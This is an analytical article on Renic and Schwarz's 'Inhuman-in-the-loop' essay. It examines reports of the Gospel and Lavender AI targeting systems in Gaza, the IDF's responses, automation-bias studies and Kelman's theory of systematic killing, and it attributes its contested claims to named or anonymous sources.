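# Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz on AI Targeting in Gaza and the "Inhuman-in-the-Loop"

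## The targeting systems reported in Gaza

Since 2021 the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have used data-analysis software to help find targets in the Gaza Strip. The software became publicly controversial during the war that began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. Israel's response killed some 15,000 Palestinians in the first six weeks, according to Gaza's Health Ministry. In December 2023 Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argued in *Inhuman-in-the-loop* that human approval of each strike does not keep such a campaign restrained.

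Renic works on the ethics of killing and the changing character of war. At the time of the essay, he was a researcher at the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies. The University of New South Wales staff page *Dr Neil Renic* now lists him as a lecturer in ethics. Schwarz is a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London who writes on military technology. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts on robotic weapons, and Schwarz is the group's vice-chair, according to the Alan Turing Institute. Their essay responds to press reports about one Israeli system, the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew). Reports on a second system, Lavender, came out four months later, so the essay does not discuss it.

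### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions, but people make the formal decision. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty banning such weapons, examined the Israeli tools in 2024 and concluded that they are not autonomous weapons. They process data for military planners, and a person separately decides whether to attack. Renic and Schwarz likewise write that the Gospel is not a fully autonomous weapon.

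People who write about these systems usually describe the human's role in relation to "the loop", the cycle from finding a target to striking it. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts unsupervised. The IDF and the intelligence officers who spoke to the press both describe a human in the loop, but they disagree about how much that human did. The term covers an officer who studies a file for a day as well as one who glances at it for a few seconds.

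### The Gospel

The Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call published *‘A mass assassination factory’*, their account of the Gospel, on 30 November 2023. It draws on conversations with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, several of whom insisted on anonymity, as well as Palestinian testimony and official statements.

According to the sources, the Gospel processes more data than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could, and recommends sites to bomb in real time. These include the private homes of people the army suspects of belonging to Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. A person reviews each target before an attack, though a former officer said that they "need not spend a lot of time" on it. Five sources said that the target file for a home also gives the number of civilians the strike may kill. Commanders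 then set a limit on predicted civilian deaths, and under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", staff could act on every file with a prediction of five or fewer. One security official recalled that in earlier operations, a house with that marking would be approved only if a senior Hamas commander lived there.

The unit behind this work, the Targets Administrative Division, dates from 2019 and has hundreds of officers and soldiers. A source who worked there compared it to a factory. He said staff had no time to examine any one target in depth and felt their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

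The best-known figure in the article comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff. He told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that during the operation of May 2021 "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". Taken at face value, the rate rose about 700-fold. But Kochavi was describing 2021, he compared wartime output with unspecified earlier years, and he counted targets produced, not targets struck.

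The IDF said that it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or about 430 a day. The daily rate was under 140 in 2021 and between 100 and 125 in 2014. OPB reported in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) that the total had passed 22,000 by mid-December 2023. Intelligence sources told +972 that the air force had run out of militarily valuable targets within weeks in 2014 and 2021. The magazine suggested that the Gospel might explain why this had not happened again, though the army had also loosened its rules on what it would bomb.

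It is unclear how much of the bombing used targets generated by the Gospel. +972's sources sorted the targets into four groups: ordinary military targets, tunnels, the homes of operatives, and "power targets". Power targets are high-rises and public buildings, which the sources said the army hits to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. By the IDF's figures, power targets made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days. Human Rights Watch, citing media reports, treats all four groups as outputs of the Gospel, but +972's sources explicitly tie the system only to the homes.

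### Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

Yuval Abraham's article *‘Lavender’*, which +972 and Local Call published on 3 April 2024, described a system that marks people, whereas the Gospel marks buildings. The article relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets.

According to the officers, a "human target" in earlier wars was a senior commander whom the army could kill at home even with civilians nearby. Analysts had to verify each commander's rank, address and whereabouts, which was feasible for a few dozen people. After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank. This made targets of tens of thousands of people, most of whom Israeli intelligence had never routinely tracked.

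Lavender was used to identify suspected militants. Developers fed it data on known militants, and it learned which characteristics they shared. It then searched for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

Lavender probably uses a technique called positive unlabeled learning, according to Human Rights Watch, which identified it from a February 2023 talk by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Human Rights Watch believes the talk described either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. Positive unlabeled learning suits cases where only one kind of example is labelled. The developers had a list of people they believed were militants, but no list of confirmed civilians, only a large population about whom they had established nothing.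 The algorithm treats resemblance to the people on the list as evidence that someone is a militant. Human Rights Watch thinks this leaves much of the result to guesswork.

Nobody outside the military knows which characteristics raise a score. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, gave sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often as examples in a 2021 book about a similar "target machine". A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the people labelled as militants in the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A model trained on such people will tend to pick out others who communicate like them, many of them civilians.

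Officers chose the score above which a person became a target. Four sources said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said this was the peak and that the number "changed all the time". He said that officers lowered the threshold on days when targets ran short, and that Lavender marked police officers and civil defence staff when officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly.

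About two weeks into the war, according to the sources, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90% were correctly identified as affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the output without examining the intelligence behind it. If 10% of the whole list was wrong, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it did not belong there. The error rate probably rose each time officers lowered the threshold, though, because doing so added people who looked less like the known militants.

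The only human review left for junior targets was a check that the person was a man, since the armed wings have no women in their ranks. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day, often just by listening to a voice. This check could not catch a civilian man whom the system had marked by mistake. B. said such mistakes happened often, typically because a militant had given his phone to a son or a brother.

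Surveillance data then linked each marked person to a family house, and tracking programs such as "Where's Daddy?" followed thousands of people at once. When one of them came home, the software alerted an officer, who marked the house for bombing. One source said he had added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had slowed. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs on junior operatives, to save expensive munitions, and these usually destroyed the whole house. Abraham also reported that some houses were bombed when the target was not at home, because nobody had verified his location in real time.

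The army fixed in advance how many civilians a strike could kill. One source put the limit at 20 for each junior operative in the first weeks, and another put it at 15. B. recalled that the limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again. The army reportedly authorised more than 100 civilian deaths in strikes on some battalion and brigade commanders.

Not all of the six were critics of the system. B. told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

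### What the IDF confirms and denies

The IDF confirms that both systems exist and that its analysts use them. On 2 November 2023, before the +972 investigations, its spokesperson said that the Gospel allows the army "to produce targets at a fast pace". The IDF (2024) gave a much fuller account in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026. According to this account, the Gospel combines separate datasets and suggests physical objects for an analyst to research. The analyst must independently examine the basis of each suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. The IDF describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and says that being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target.

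| Claim | Who made it | The IDF's position |
|---|---|---|
| 100 new targets a day in 2021 | Kochavi, on the record | Confirms fast production; denies that the software generates targets on its own |
| 37,000 people marked | Four anonymous officers | Denies that Lavender is a list of people eligible for attack |
| Errors in about 10% of cases | Anonymous officers, citing an internal check | Gives no error rate; maintains that the tools reduce mistakes |
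| About 20 seconds of review | One anonymous officer, B. | Requires an independent examination by an analyst |
| 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior operative | Two anonymous officers, one for each figure | Requires an individual assessment for every strike |
| Tracking people to their homes | Anonymous officers; Human Rights Watch confirmed that a tool with this function exists | Does not mention the tool in its account |

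Much of the IDF's reply concerns what its procedures require, whereas the officers were describing what they did. Both accounts can be accurate, because a rule can require independent examination even if no one had time to carry it out in October 2023. Records of how long analysts spent on each target would do more to settle the matter than another statement of the rules, but the IDF has not published them.

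The conflicting accounts of Lavender are harder to reconcile. In April 2024, the IDF denied to the Guardian that it used any AI tool that identifies militants or estimates how likely someone is to be one. Yet in a 2023 talk, the Unit 8200 data science chief had described a tool that ranked people by their similarity to known militants, with a cut-off set by officers. He added that humans make the final decisions. In July 2025, the IDF told reporters for The National's *Data-driven deaths* that Lavender "creates a recommendation for who the intelligence officer should look into". This account still leaves the decision to the officer, but it goes beyond the IDF's earlier description of Lavender as simply a database.

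### Evidence from outside the military

In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website, apparently posted there by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census, a running count of attacks, and the surnames of the largest extended families in each block. It resembled press descriptions of a fourth tool, which tracks over a million mobile phones to estimate how many civilians have left an area. Human Rights Watch could not definitively confirm where the data came from or how the army used it, and could not document when or where the army had used any of the four tools. It warned that phone masts give only a rough location, and that power cuts and damaged networks make the estimate worse, so a commander might wrongly conclude that a neighbourhood was empty. It concluded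 that the four tools rely on faulty data and may be increasing the danger to civilians.

Later reporting has added detail but little first-hand confirmation. The National reported in 2025 that the army routinely accepts 80% confidence that a target is legitimate. Chris Daniels, a former British army officer who works for a machine-learning company, told the newspaper he had learned from contacts that the required figure might be 95% for a minor target and as low as 60% for an important one. The National also repeated the claim of a 20-second review, but its source was an analyst who said she had heard it, so the report does not independently confirm B.'s account. An Israeli source involved in AI and intelligence-gathering told the newspaper that the army uses Lavender "a lot", but called the idea that AI was killing large numbers of innocent people "fantastical".

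In 2024, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, wrote in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. Israeli officers have meanwhile become more willing to talk about AI in general. In 2026, the commander of the IDF's Matzpen data unit described to Ynet, in *Seconds that save lives*, how shared digital systems connect headquarters with pilots and ground troops in the campaign in Iran and Lebanon.

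## Why human approval does not ensure restraint

Renic and Schwarz observe that a team of operators, lawyers and others decides whether to bomb one of the Gospel's targets. They note that some people take comfort from this because it seems to rule out killing by machine alone, but they call that comfort "misplaced". They argue that human involvement is not enough and that what matters is humanity, by which they mean a commitment to decency and restraint and a refusal to define the targetable enemy too broadly.

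Renic and Schwarz never define "inhuman-in-the-loop", but this passage suggests what they mean. A human in the loop is someone whose approval the process requires, and the process is inhuman when that person is present but nobody exercises restraint. An officer who approves every name on an overbroad list meets the approval requirement without protecting the people who should not be on the list.

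Restraint in this sense requires more than obeying the law. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) treats responsibility as a relation between persons, in which everyone affected by the use of force counts as a human being, not a datapoint. She adds that lawful acts are not always ethical, so her objection could still apply even if lawyers had properly cleared every strike in Gaza.

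### What the approving officer can know

Renic and Schwarz doubt that the people who approve targets know enough to judge them. The systems draw on vast amounts of data, and an operator is unlikely to know what data a system has, what its developers trained it on, how often it is right, or who decided what counts as right. Frequent updates make this worse, because an officer may have learned over several months that the suggestions are usually sound, but only from earlier versions of the software.

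Later reporting partly supports this. In December 2024 The Washington Post published an investigation based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the Israeli systems. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the reports that senior commanders received did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. One former official doubted that the people who wrote the reports knew either. The opacity was therefore worst for the people with the most authority, but it came from how the unit wrote its reports, which the unit could have changed without changing the software.

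Renic and Schwarz's other reason is time pressure. They argue that people working with a machine under such pressure typically prefer acting to not acting, and that this has "likely proven true" in Gaza. Their evidence is the rate at which the Gospel produced targets. That rate is evidence of pressure, but not of how officers responded to it.

Renic and Schwarz then make their boldest claim, that target expansion, not refinement, is "the point and outcome of such systems". In Israel's case, it is fairly clear that expansion was the outcome, and there is good evidence that it was also the purpose. According to the Post, Yossi Sariel of Unit 8200 wrote in his 2021 book that AI would "blast open" the "human bottleneck" in wartime. The claim may not hold for "such systems" in general, since an army could buy similar software to check a list it already had. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris,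 2024) quotes the line in a discussion that goes beyond its original subject to include Lavender.

Rosa Villar, a doctoral researcher at the University of Aberdeen, made a legal version of the argument in 2026 on Opinio Juris, the blog that had published the original essay. Villar's *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* distinguishes control over an attack from judgment about it. An officer has control if he can approve or reject the attack, but to exercise judgment he must assess whether that particular attack is lawful, which requires knowing the circumstances. For example, a civilian who joins the fighting loses legal protection only while he takes part, and a profile assembled from correlations in data does not show what he is doing now. Villar argues that if the officer has only the profile, his authorisation is "nominal input".

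Villar objects only to some uses of software here. She says a tool that gathers and displays information leaves the officer free to judge, but one that turns the information into a finished target does not. This distinction seems too sharp, because an officer with enough time can open the file behind a finished target and check it himself, and the IDF says its analysts must do so. Her argument is strongest when the officer has no time to check.

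### How much time there was

In April 2024, after the first reports on Lavender, Schwarz wrote about it on her own in *Gaza war*. She grants that Lavender is not an autonomous weapon and that outsiders can hardly verify how the army used it. But she argues that such systems speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, and so make killing progressively more autonomous.

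Schwarz writes that the people who run the system can define the features of a militant "as stringently or as loosely as is desired", and that they were under pressure to produce targets. One of +972's sources recalled, "We were constantly being pressured: bring us more targets." She also writes that one of Lavender's key equations seems to have been "male equals militant". In the officers' account, this was the human reviewer's check, not Lavender's. If they are right, humans applied the crudest test in the process, which supports her argument more strongly.

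Schwarz thinks the trend extends well beyond Israel and cites Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that began in 2017 by analysing sensor data and now recommends targets. She refers to reporting by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson that an operator using Maven could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. An army officer learning the system described agreeing with its conclusions as "Accept. Accept, Accept".

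Approving 80 targets an hour leaves 45 seconds for each, and approving 30 leaves two minutes. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target. At that rate, reviewing all 37,000 names on Lavender's reported list would take about 206 hours, so ten officers working eight-hour days could finish in under three days.

It is worth asking what a slower review would have cost. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed Israel's target factory around the clock early in the war, and that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Suppose that all 300 worked 12 hours a day on Lavender's list and nothing else:

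| Time per name | Total work | Time for 300 people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | About 6 hours |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | About 10 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | About 51 days |

These people had other work, including the Gospel's recommendations, so the real times would have been longer. Still, an hour for each name seems feasible for an army at war for many months. If officers spent 20 seconds on each, the most likely explanation is that their commanders wanted the names sooner.

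Faster approval does not have to mean a worse decision. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) says that the current version of Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour. It quotes Drew Cukor, the programme's founding director, who said that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software does the collecting, an officer might think harder in 45 seconds than he once did in two minutes. This is a good reason not to read too much into the figures of 80 and 30. But the performance figures that CSIS gives are about speed and staffing. In one series of exercises, for instance, about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. CSIS gives no comparable figures for the quality of the decisions.

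Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 a day afterwards, according to Manson's reporting as summarised by GZERO Media (2026). At 45 seconds each, approving 5,000 targets would take 62.5 hours, so three reviewers on duty at all times could keep up. Requiring human approval would therefore barely slow such a system. Manson worries that commanders still make the final decision but are losing the ability to cross-check it.

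### Fewer mistakes per target, more mistakes in total

These tools would not necessarily reduce the number of people killed by mistake, even if they make targeting more accurate, as the IDF claims in reply to its critics.

In a hypothetical case, an army attacks 1,000 targets, 10% of whom it has wrongly marked as militants, so it makes 100 errors. It then adopts better software, which halves the error rate to 5% but lets it attack 10,000 targets, and the errors rise to 500. The rate would have to drop to 1% to keep the errors at 100. If each strike also kills two bystanders, bystander deaths rise from 2,000 to 20,000, and identifying the targets more accurately would not reduce that number.

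The case assumes that the army uses its better software to attack more targets. Had it stuck to 1,000, the errors would have fallen to 50. The argument therefore depends on the claim about target expansion, since greater accuracy would otherwise be an improvement. Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, two scholars of international law, think this expansion happens in practice. In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), they argue that AI leads to more targets but not necessarily to more accurate targeting, and that precision is a misleading measure if overall violence grows.

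The extra strikes need not be illegal. International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, permits armies to attack enemy forces but does not oblige them to attack every lawful target. In the past, armies often could not do so because finding targets took too long. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) makes a theoretical rather than empirical argument that this incapacity limited destruction and that target-generating software removes the limit. If he is right, an army can become much more destructive without breaking the law, and a lawyer who reviews each strike separately will find nothing wrong.

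### Was it the software or the policy?

A sceptic will say that people made these choices. Israeli commanders decided to allow strikes on junior militants at home and to accept more civilian deaths in each strike. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told the Post that the acceptable ratio in 2014 was one civilian for one high-level militant. In this war, the reported ratio is 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant. The Post's sources also said that the army originally required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm Lavender's predictions, but cut this to one at the start of the war. They said soldiers sometimes attacked with none. One source thought halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but said "the problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work."

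Noah Sylvia, a critic and analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, has changed his view. In *Israel's Targeting AI*, written after the first reports on the Gospel, he doubted that the system could do what the press described. It would have to accept data in many formats, weigh the reliability of each item, combine the items with existing records and produce a usable target, allegedly with an estimate of civilian deaths. Sylvia thought it much more likely that software picked out patterns and humans created the targets. He added that Israel had dense surveillance of Gaza, plenty of precision weapons and military lawyers who had to sign off on every target. He concluded that the army struck every target "with the full knowledge and consent of human IDF operators".

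By July 2024 he had read the reports on Lavender, which he said challenged many assumptions. He now thought it unlikely that a lawyer had rigorously examined every strike. It seemed clear to him that the IDF had used AI "to expand and expedite" its targeting rather than refine it. Renic and Schwarz had made a similar point seven months earlier. Yet in the same RUSI article he blames any failure of accuracy or discrimination "solely on human choices". In *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza*, Sylvia (2025) again holds that an army's operating procedures ultimately determine what its AI does.

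Sylvia's phrase "full knowledge" fits a commander who orders a strike after reading that it will probably kill 15 civilians. It fits poorly when an officer spends 20 seconds approving a strike on a man whom Lavender has wrongly marked, because the officer has consented without finding out that the man is a civilian. Yet the officer is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes.

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies the Israeli military's use of AI, also emphasised human decisions. Her April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, responded to press commentary that imagined weapons escaping human control. The experts she interviewed blamed deliberate decisions by people. One of them, the technology journalist Brian Merchant, said that the problem was not the AI but "what the AI lets militaries do". In his account, AI gives them a rationale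 for more violence, so the software still plays a part. By 2026 Goodfriend was setting out to show, in *Israel, AI, and the Military*, how AI is "corroding the ethical landscape of militarism".

Renic and Schwarz hold policy partly responsible. They write that Israel's military had explicitly renounced a more restrictive approach to targeting, and they call the result a humanitarian catastrophe. They answer the sceptic by identifying two faults, a disregard for restraint and a kind of system built for speed and scale, and they argue that correcting the first "will not automatically free us" from the second.

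This answer is reasonable, and much of the disagreement with Sylvia goes away once blame and causation are kept apart. Sylvia is talking about blame, and people can be wholly to blame for a campaign they could not have carried out without the software. According to two of the Post's sources, Israel's stock of targets ran low early in the war, and the Gospel refilled it quickly enough for the bombing to continue without a break. Permissive rules and a long target list each do much less harm without the other.

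I think critics could fairly say that Renic and Schwarz go too far when they write that AI targeting systems "will forever make difficult" the exercise of restrained violence.

People set the goals of speed and scale, so an army could cap the number of targets it attacks in a day or require an hour's study of each file. To defend "forever", Renic and Schwarz would have to show that armies that buy these systems will never accept such limits. Maven shows that a second army also prizes speed, which is some evidence for that claim but far from enough to establish it.

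One soldier's story in the Post supports their more modest point. His unit had to estimate civilian casualties for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software compared the number of phones connecting to a nearby mast with the number of people thought to live in the district, and showed a green light if occupancy was 25% or less. It did not account for children without phones or phones that had run out of power. Without the software, the soldier said, the army might have telephoned residents to see who was home, which would have been slower but more accurate. The software seems to have displaced a better check, though someone still had to decide that the faster estimate was good enough.

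### Evidence that would separate the two causes

By the IDF's own figures, its daily rate of attack rose only a little between 2014 and 2021, when it had the Gospel. The rate then more than tripled in the first weeks of the 2023 war, when the army also had looser rules. This rough comparison favours the sceptic, because the large increase came with the looser rules. But the army's war aims had changed as well, and its software may have improved. Nor does the daily rate measure the effect that the Post's sources described, which was to keep the bombing going once the old list ran low.

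It is also not known how many strikes began with the software. According to the Post, the IDF announced on 2 November 2023 that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. But at the early-war rate of about 430 a day, the army would have bombed about 11,600 targets in total by then. Either the Gospel contributed to nearly every strike or, more plausibly, 12,000 is the total number of targets bombed, with or without its help.

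Comparing weeks within the war would give better evidence, because the limit on civilian deaths reportedly changed from week to week. If the number of strikes rose and fell with the limit while the software stayed the same, policy accounted for much of the change. To isolate the software's effect, one would compare targets it suggested with targets analysts found themselves, under the same rules and in the same weeks. The comparison would cover how long officers spent on each target, how many they rejected and how many turned out to be mistakes. If about one in ten of Lavender's suggestions was wrong and officers rejected almost none, their approval was nominal in Villar's sense.

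Even with such records, nobody could observe the same war without the software. Shereshevsky considers it an open question whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy less without these systems or would bomb as widely as human capacity allowed. Some of the records may also be incomplete, because reports to senior commanders did not distinguish the machine's recommendations from people's.

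## How systematic killing weakens moral restraint

The essay's theory comes from *Crimes of Dispassion*, a longer article on autonomous weapons that Renic and Schwarz published at the start of December 2023. It argues that cold, organised killing has moral dangers of its own, and that taking anger and fear out of war does not remove them. The article responds to the view that machines might behave better than soldiers because they do not panic or want revenge.

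Renic and Schwarz accept that soldiers commit atrocities out of rage, fear and hatred, but argue that this explains only some atrocities. Officials and soldiers have also killed huge numbers of people calmly, as a job, by sorting them into categories and working through lists of them. A weapon without emotions would never massacre a village in revenge, but it might make this kind of killing easier.

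Renic and Schwarz worry about "intensified systematization", in which classifying people and calculating how best to eliminate them crowd out every other consideration. They do not object to all organisation in war, since armies need it and the laws of war are themselves a set of fixed rules. They describe a spectrum that runs from ordinary military routine to genocide. One of their examples is the Nazi camps, where each prisoner wore a coloured triangle that showed his category. They chose it because the process is easiest to see in its worst form, and they write that the violence of AI weapons is "not morally close" to the mass killings of the twentieth century. That is fair, but if two processes are alike in kind and very different in degree, we cannot use the worse one to judge how much harm the milder one does.

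Renic and Schwarz first describe the harm to targets. A classifier compares a person's data with patterns it has learned and estimates the probability that he belongs to a category such as "enemy". He cannot know how it combined his data, or object. Fixed categories also hide differences between people, including whether they are legitimate targets. If a militant lends his phone to his brother, the data may not distinguish the brother from the militant.

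Renic and Schwarz accept that a bomb does the same thing to a body whether a person or a machine chose the target. They argue that the wrong lies in having a machine choose, because it cannot recognise everything that makes a person liable to attack or protects him from it.

Systematic killing also harms those who carry it out. They lose moral agency, meaning the ability to judge what they are doing, take responsibility for it and stop.

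### Kelman's three processes

To explain this second harm, Renic and Schwarz turn to the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who asked in 1973 how people come to take part in massacres. Kelman focused on three conditions that weaken people's normal inhibitions against violence: authorization, routinization and dehumanization. He thought that hostility towards the victims also mattered but was not the main cause.

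**Authorization** happens when a legitimate authority orders, encourages or quietly tolerates violence. People then accept the violence more readily because the decision seems to belong to somebody else, who may in turn defer to a superior. Renic and Schwarz think software can acquire a similar authority. Operators rarely understand how it reaches its results, which seem neutral and smarter than their own judgment. This makes the results harder to challenge, and perhaps makes operators less willing to try.

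Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. For example, an analyst who has doubts about a house on his screen might approve the strike anyway because the system has processed far more data than he has.

**Routinization** turns killing into a series of small, familiar tasks. People have fewer decisions to make, and they attend to the details of a task rather than its meaning. With AI, one group designs the system, another sets its parameters and a third acts on its output, so each holds only a small part of the responsibility. Renic and Schwarz add that uncertainty about a target is morally useful because it gives people a reason to stop and think. The analyst in this case checks that the coordinates match, that the file is complete and that predicted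 civilian deaths fall below the limit. He does each task properly and opens the next file without having had to ask whether the strike was worth a family's lives.

**Dehumanization** denies victims their human status, so moral principles no longer seem to apply to them. Kelman thought it also damages perpetrators, because a man who obeys without question and works by rote stops acting on his own values. Renic and Schwarz see both effects in AI weapons, which represent people as patterns and separate thinking from feeling in the people who use these weapons. Our analyst might know a target only by a number and a score, and be unable to say that evening why he approved a strike on that man and not another.

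### Vietnam and the drone programme

Renic and Schwarz use two American cases to show these processes at work in wars that were not genocidal. In Vietnam, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense and a former Ford executive, tried to manage the war through statistics. The key statistic was the body count, which pushed units to kill as many suspected enemies as possible. Wayne Smith, a US medic, recalled "a real incentivizing of death". Soldiers also defined the enemy so broadly that a conical hat or loose black clothes could make someone a suspect.

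In Vietnam, as in the reports from Gaza, commanders wanted numbers, and the definition of an enemy could be stretched to supply them. But American forces did this without AI, so the case supports the general theory about systematic killing better than it supports a specific worry about AI. Renic and Schwarz themselves say that such killing is older than the technology. The violence in Vietnam was also not purely dispassionate, since frightened and angry soldiers killed civilians too, and the body count gave them an excuse.

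The US drone programme is a closer match, because people controlled the strikes. Officials first justified it as a way to kill confirmed top-level terrorists. Standards slipped as the killing became routine, and the journalist Ryan Devereaux described the later targets as "a never-ending stream of nobodies". An intelligence source said analysts called a person a "selector" and eventually stopped using his name. Barack Obama later said the machinery had become too easy to use and he had to impose reforms.

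In a footnote, Renic and Schwarz write that dehumanization in the drone programme worked mainly at the level of policy, and that many accounts stress how intimate and distressing the strikes could be. This fits poorly with the theory that working inside such a system dulls the conscience. They could answer that an analyst who sees only a score and a file is more distant from his target than a drone crew watching a video feed. That is plausible, but it needs evidence from analysts. Obama's reforms also suggest that leaders can tighten such a system when they want to.

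### From autonomous weapons to the Gospel

The essay applies this theory to the Gospel. Renic and Schwarz write that their earlier article raised "precisely this concern" about humans working with AI. The article's conclusion does mention AI-infused killing in general, but most of its argument is about autonomous weapons.

The argument about reducing people to data is the easiest to apply to AI targeting in Gaza, because a scoring system does this no matter who gives the final approval. It fits Lavender better than the Gospel, whose files show the people in a house mainly as a predicted number of deaths. The argument about division of labour also applies, since one of +972's sources compared his unit to a factory.

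Renic and Schwarz concede that people often fail to show restraint, but their strongest objection to autonomous weapons is that such weapons lack the capacity for it. That objection does not apply to an officer who reviews the Gospel's suggestions, because he has that capacity. Whether he uses it is a factual question that theory about machines cannot settle.

Doing nothing also has opposite effects in the two cases. An autonomous weapon's attack goes ahead if its supervisor is too tired or too trusting of the machine to intervene, whereas a strike based on a Gospel file does not happen if the officer ignores the file. Passivity alone therefore cannot explain hasty approvals, so Renic and Schwarz also need their claim that people under time pressure prefer acting to not acting.

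Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, develops that claim in a discussion of decisions to go to war. He calls the tendency "action bias" and illustrates it with goalkeepers, who tend to dive for a penalty when they could stand still. He offers the hurried reviews of Lavender's targets as a warning, though "not a perfect parallel". The goalkeeper comparison is weaker here because goalkeepers are not ordered to dive more often, whereas Israeli officers reportedly faced constant demands for more targets. Their haste may have been compliance rather than bias.

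### Do people defer to software as they obey orders?

Kelman was explaining what people do under human authority. A superior can punish a soldier who refuses, and the soldier can tell himself that the superior is responsible. A computer cannot punish anyone, so if people still defer to it, they may do so for other reasons.

In some experiments, people very readily give way to a machine's advice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change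 their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

The robot had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, but when it disagreed, they reversed their answers 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. Laboratory participants' initial answers were right in 72% of trials, but their accuracy fell to 54% when the robot disagreed. The participants were civilians, and the researchers stress that the task does not resemble real military targeting.

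Results are less alarming for a task whose answers are easier to check. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer, received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers estimated that people who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may be riskier than none, although changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right.

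Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers' model estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

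They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure looks inflated. The comparison has about as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice in total, so it seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed.

Holbrook's participants gave way much more often than the cadets, partly because Holbrook and colleagues give the rate for disagreements alone. The larger reason is probably that their participants could not look at the evidence again. Those who gave way had also been less sure initially, rating their confidence at 49 out of 100 in the laboratory, against 66 for those who held firm. If access to the evidence explains much of the gap, then much depends on whether an analyst can check a recommendation. An analyst who opens the underlying intelligence is in a position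 like the cadets', while one who has 20 seconds and a voice recording is closer to Holbrook's participants, who were trying to remember a symbol.

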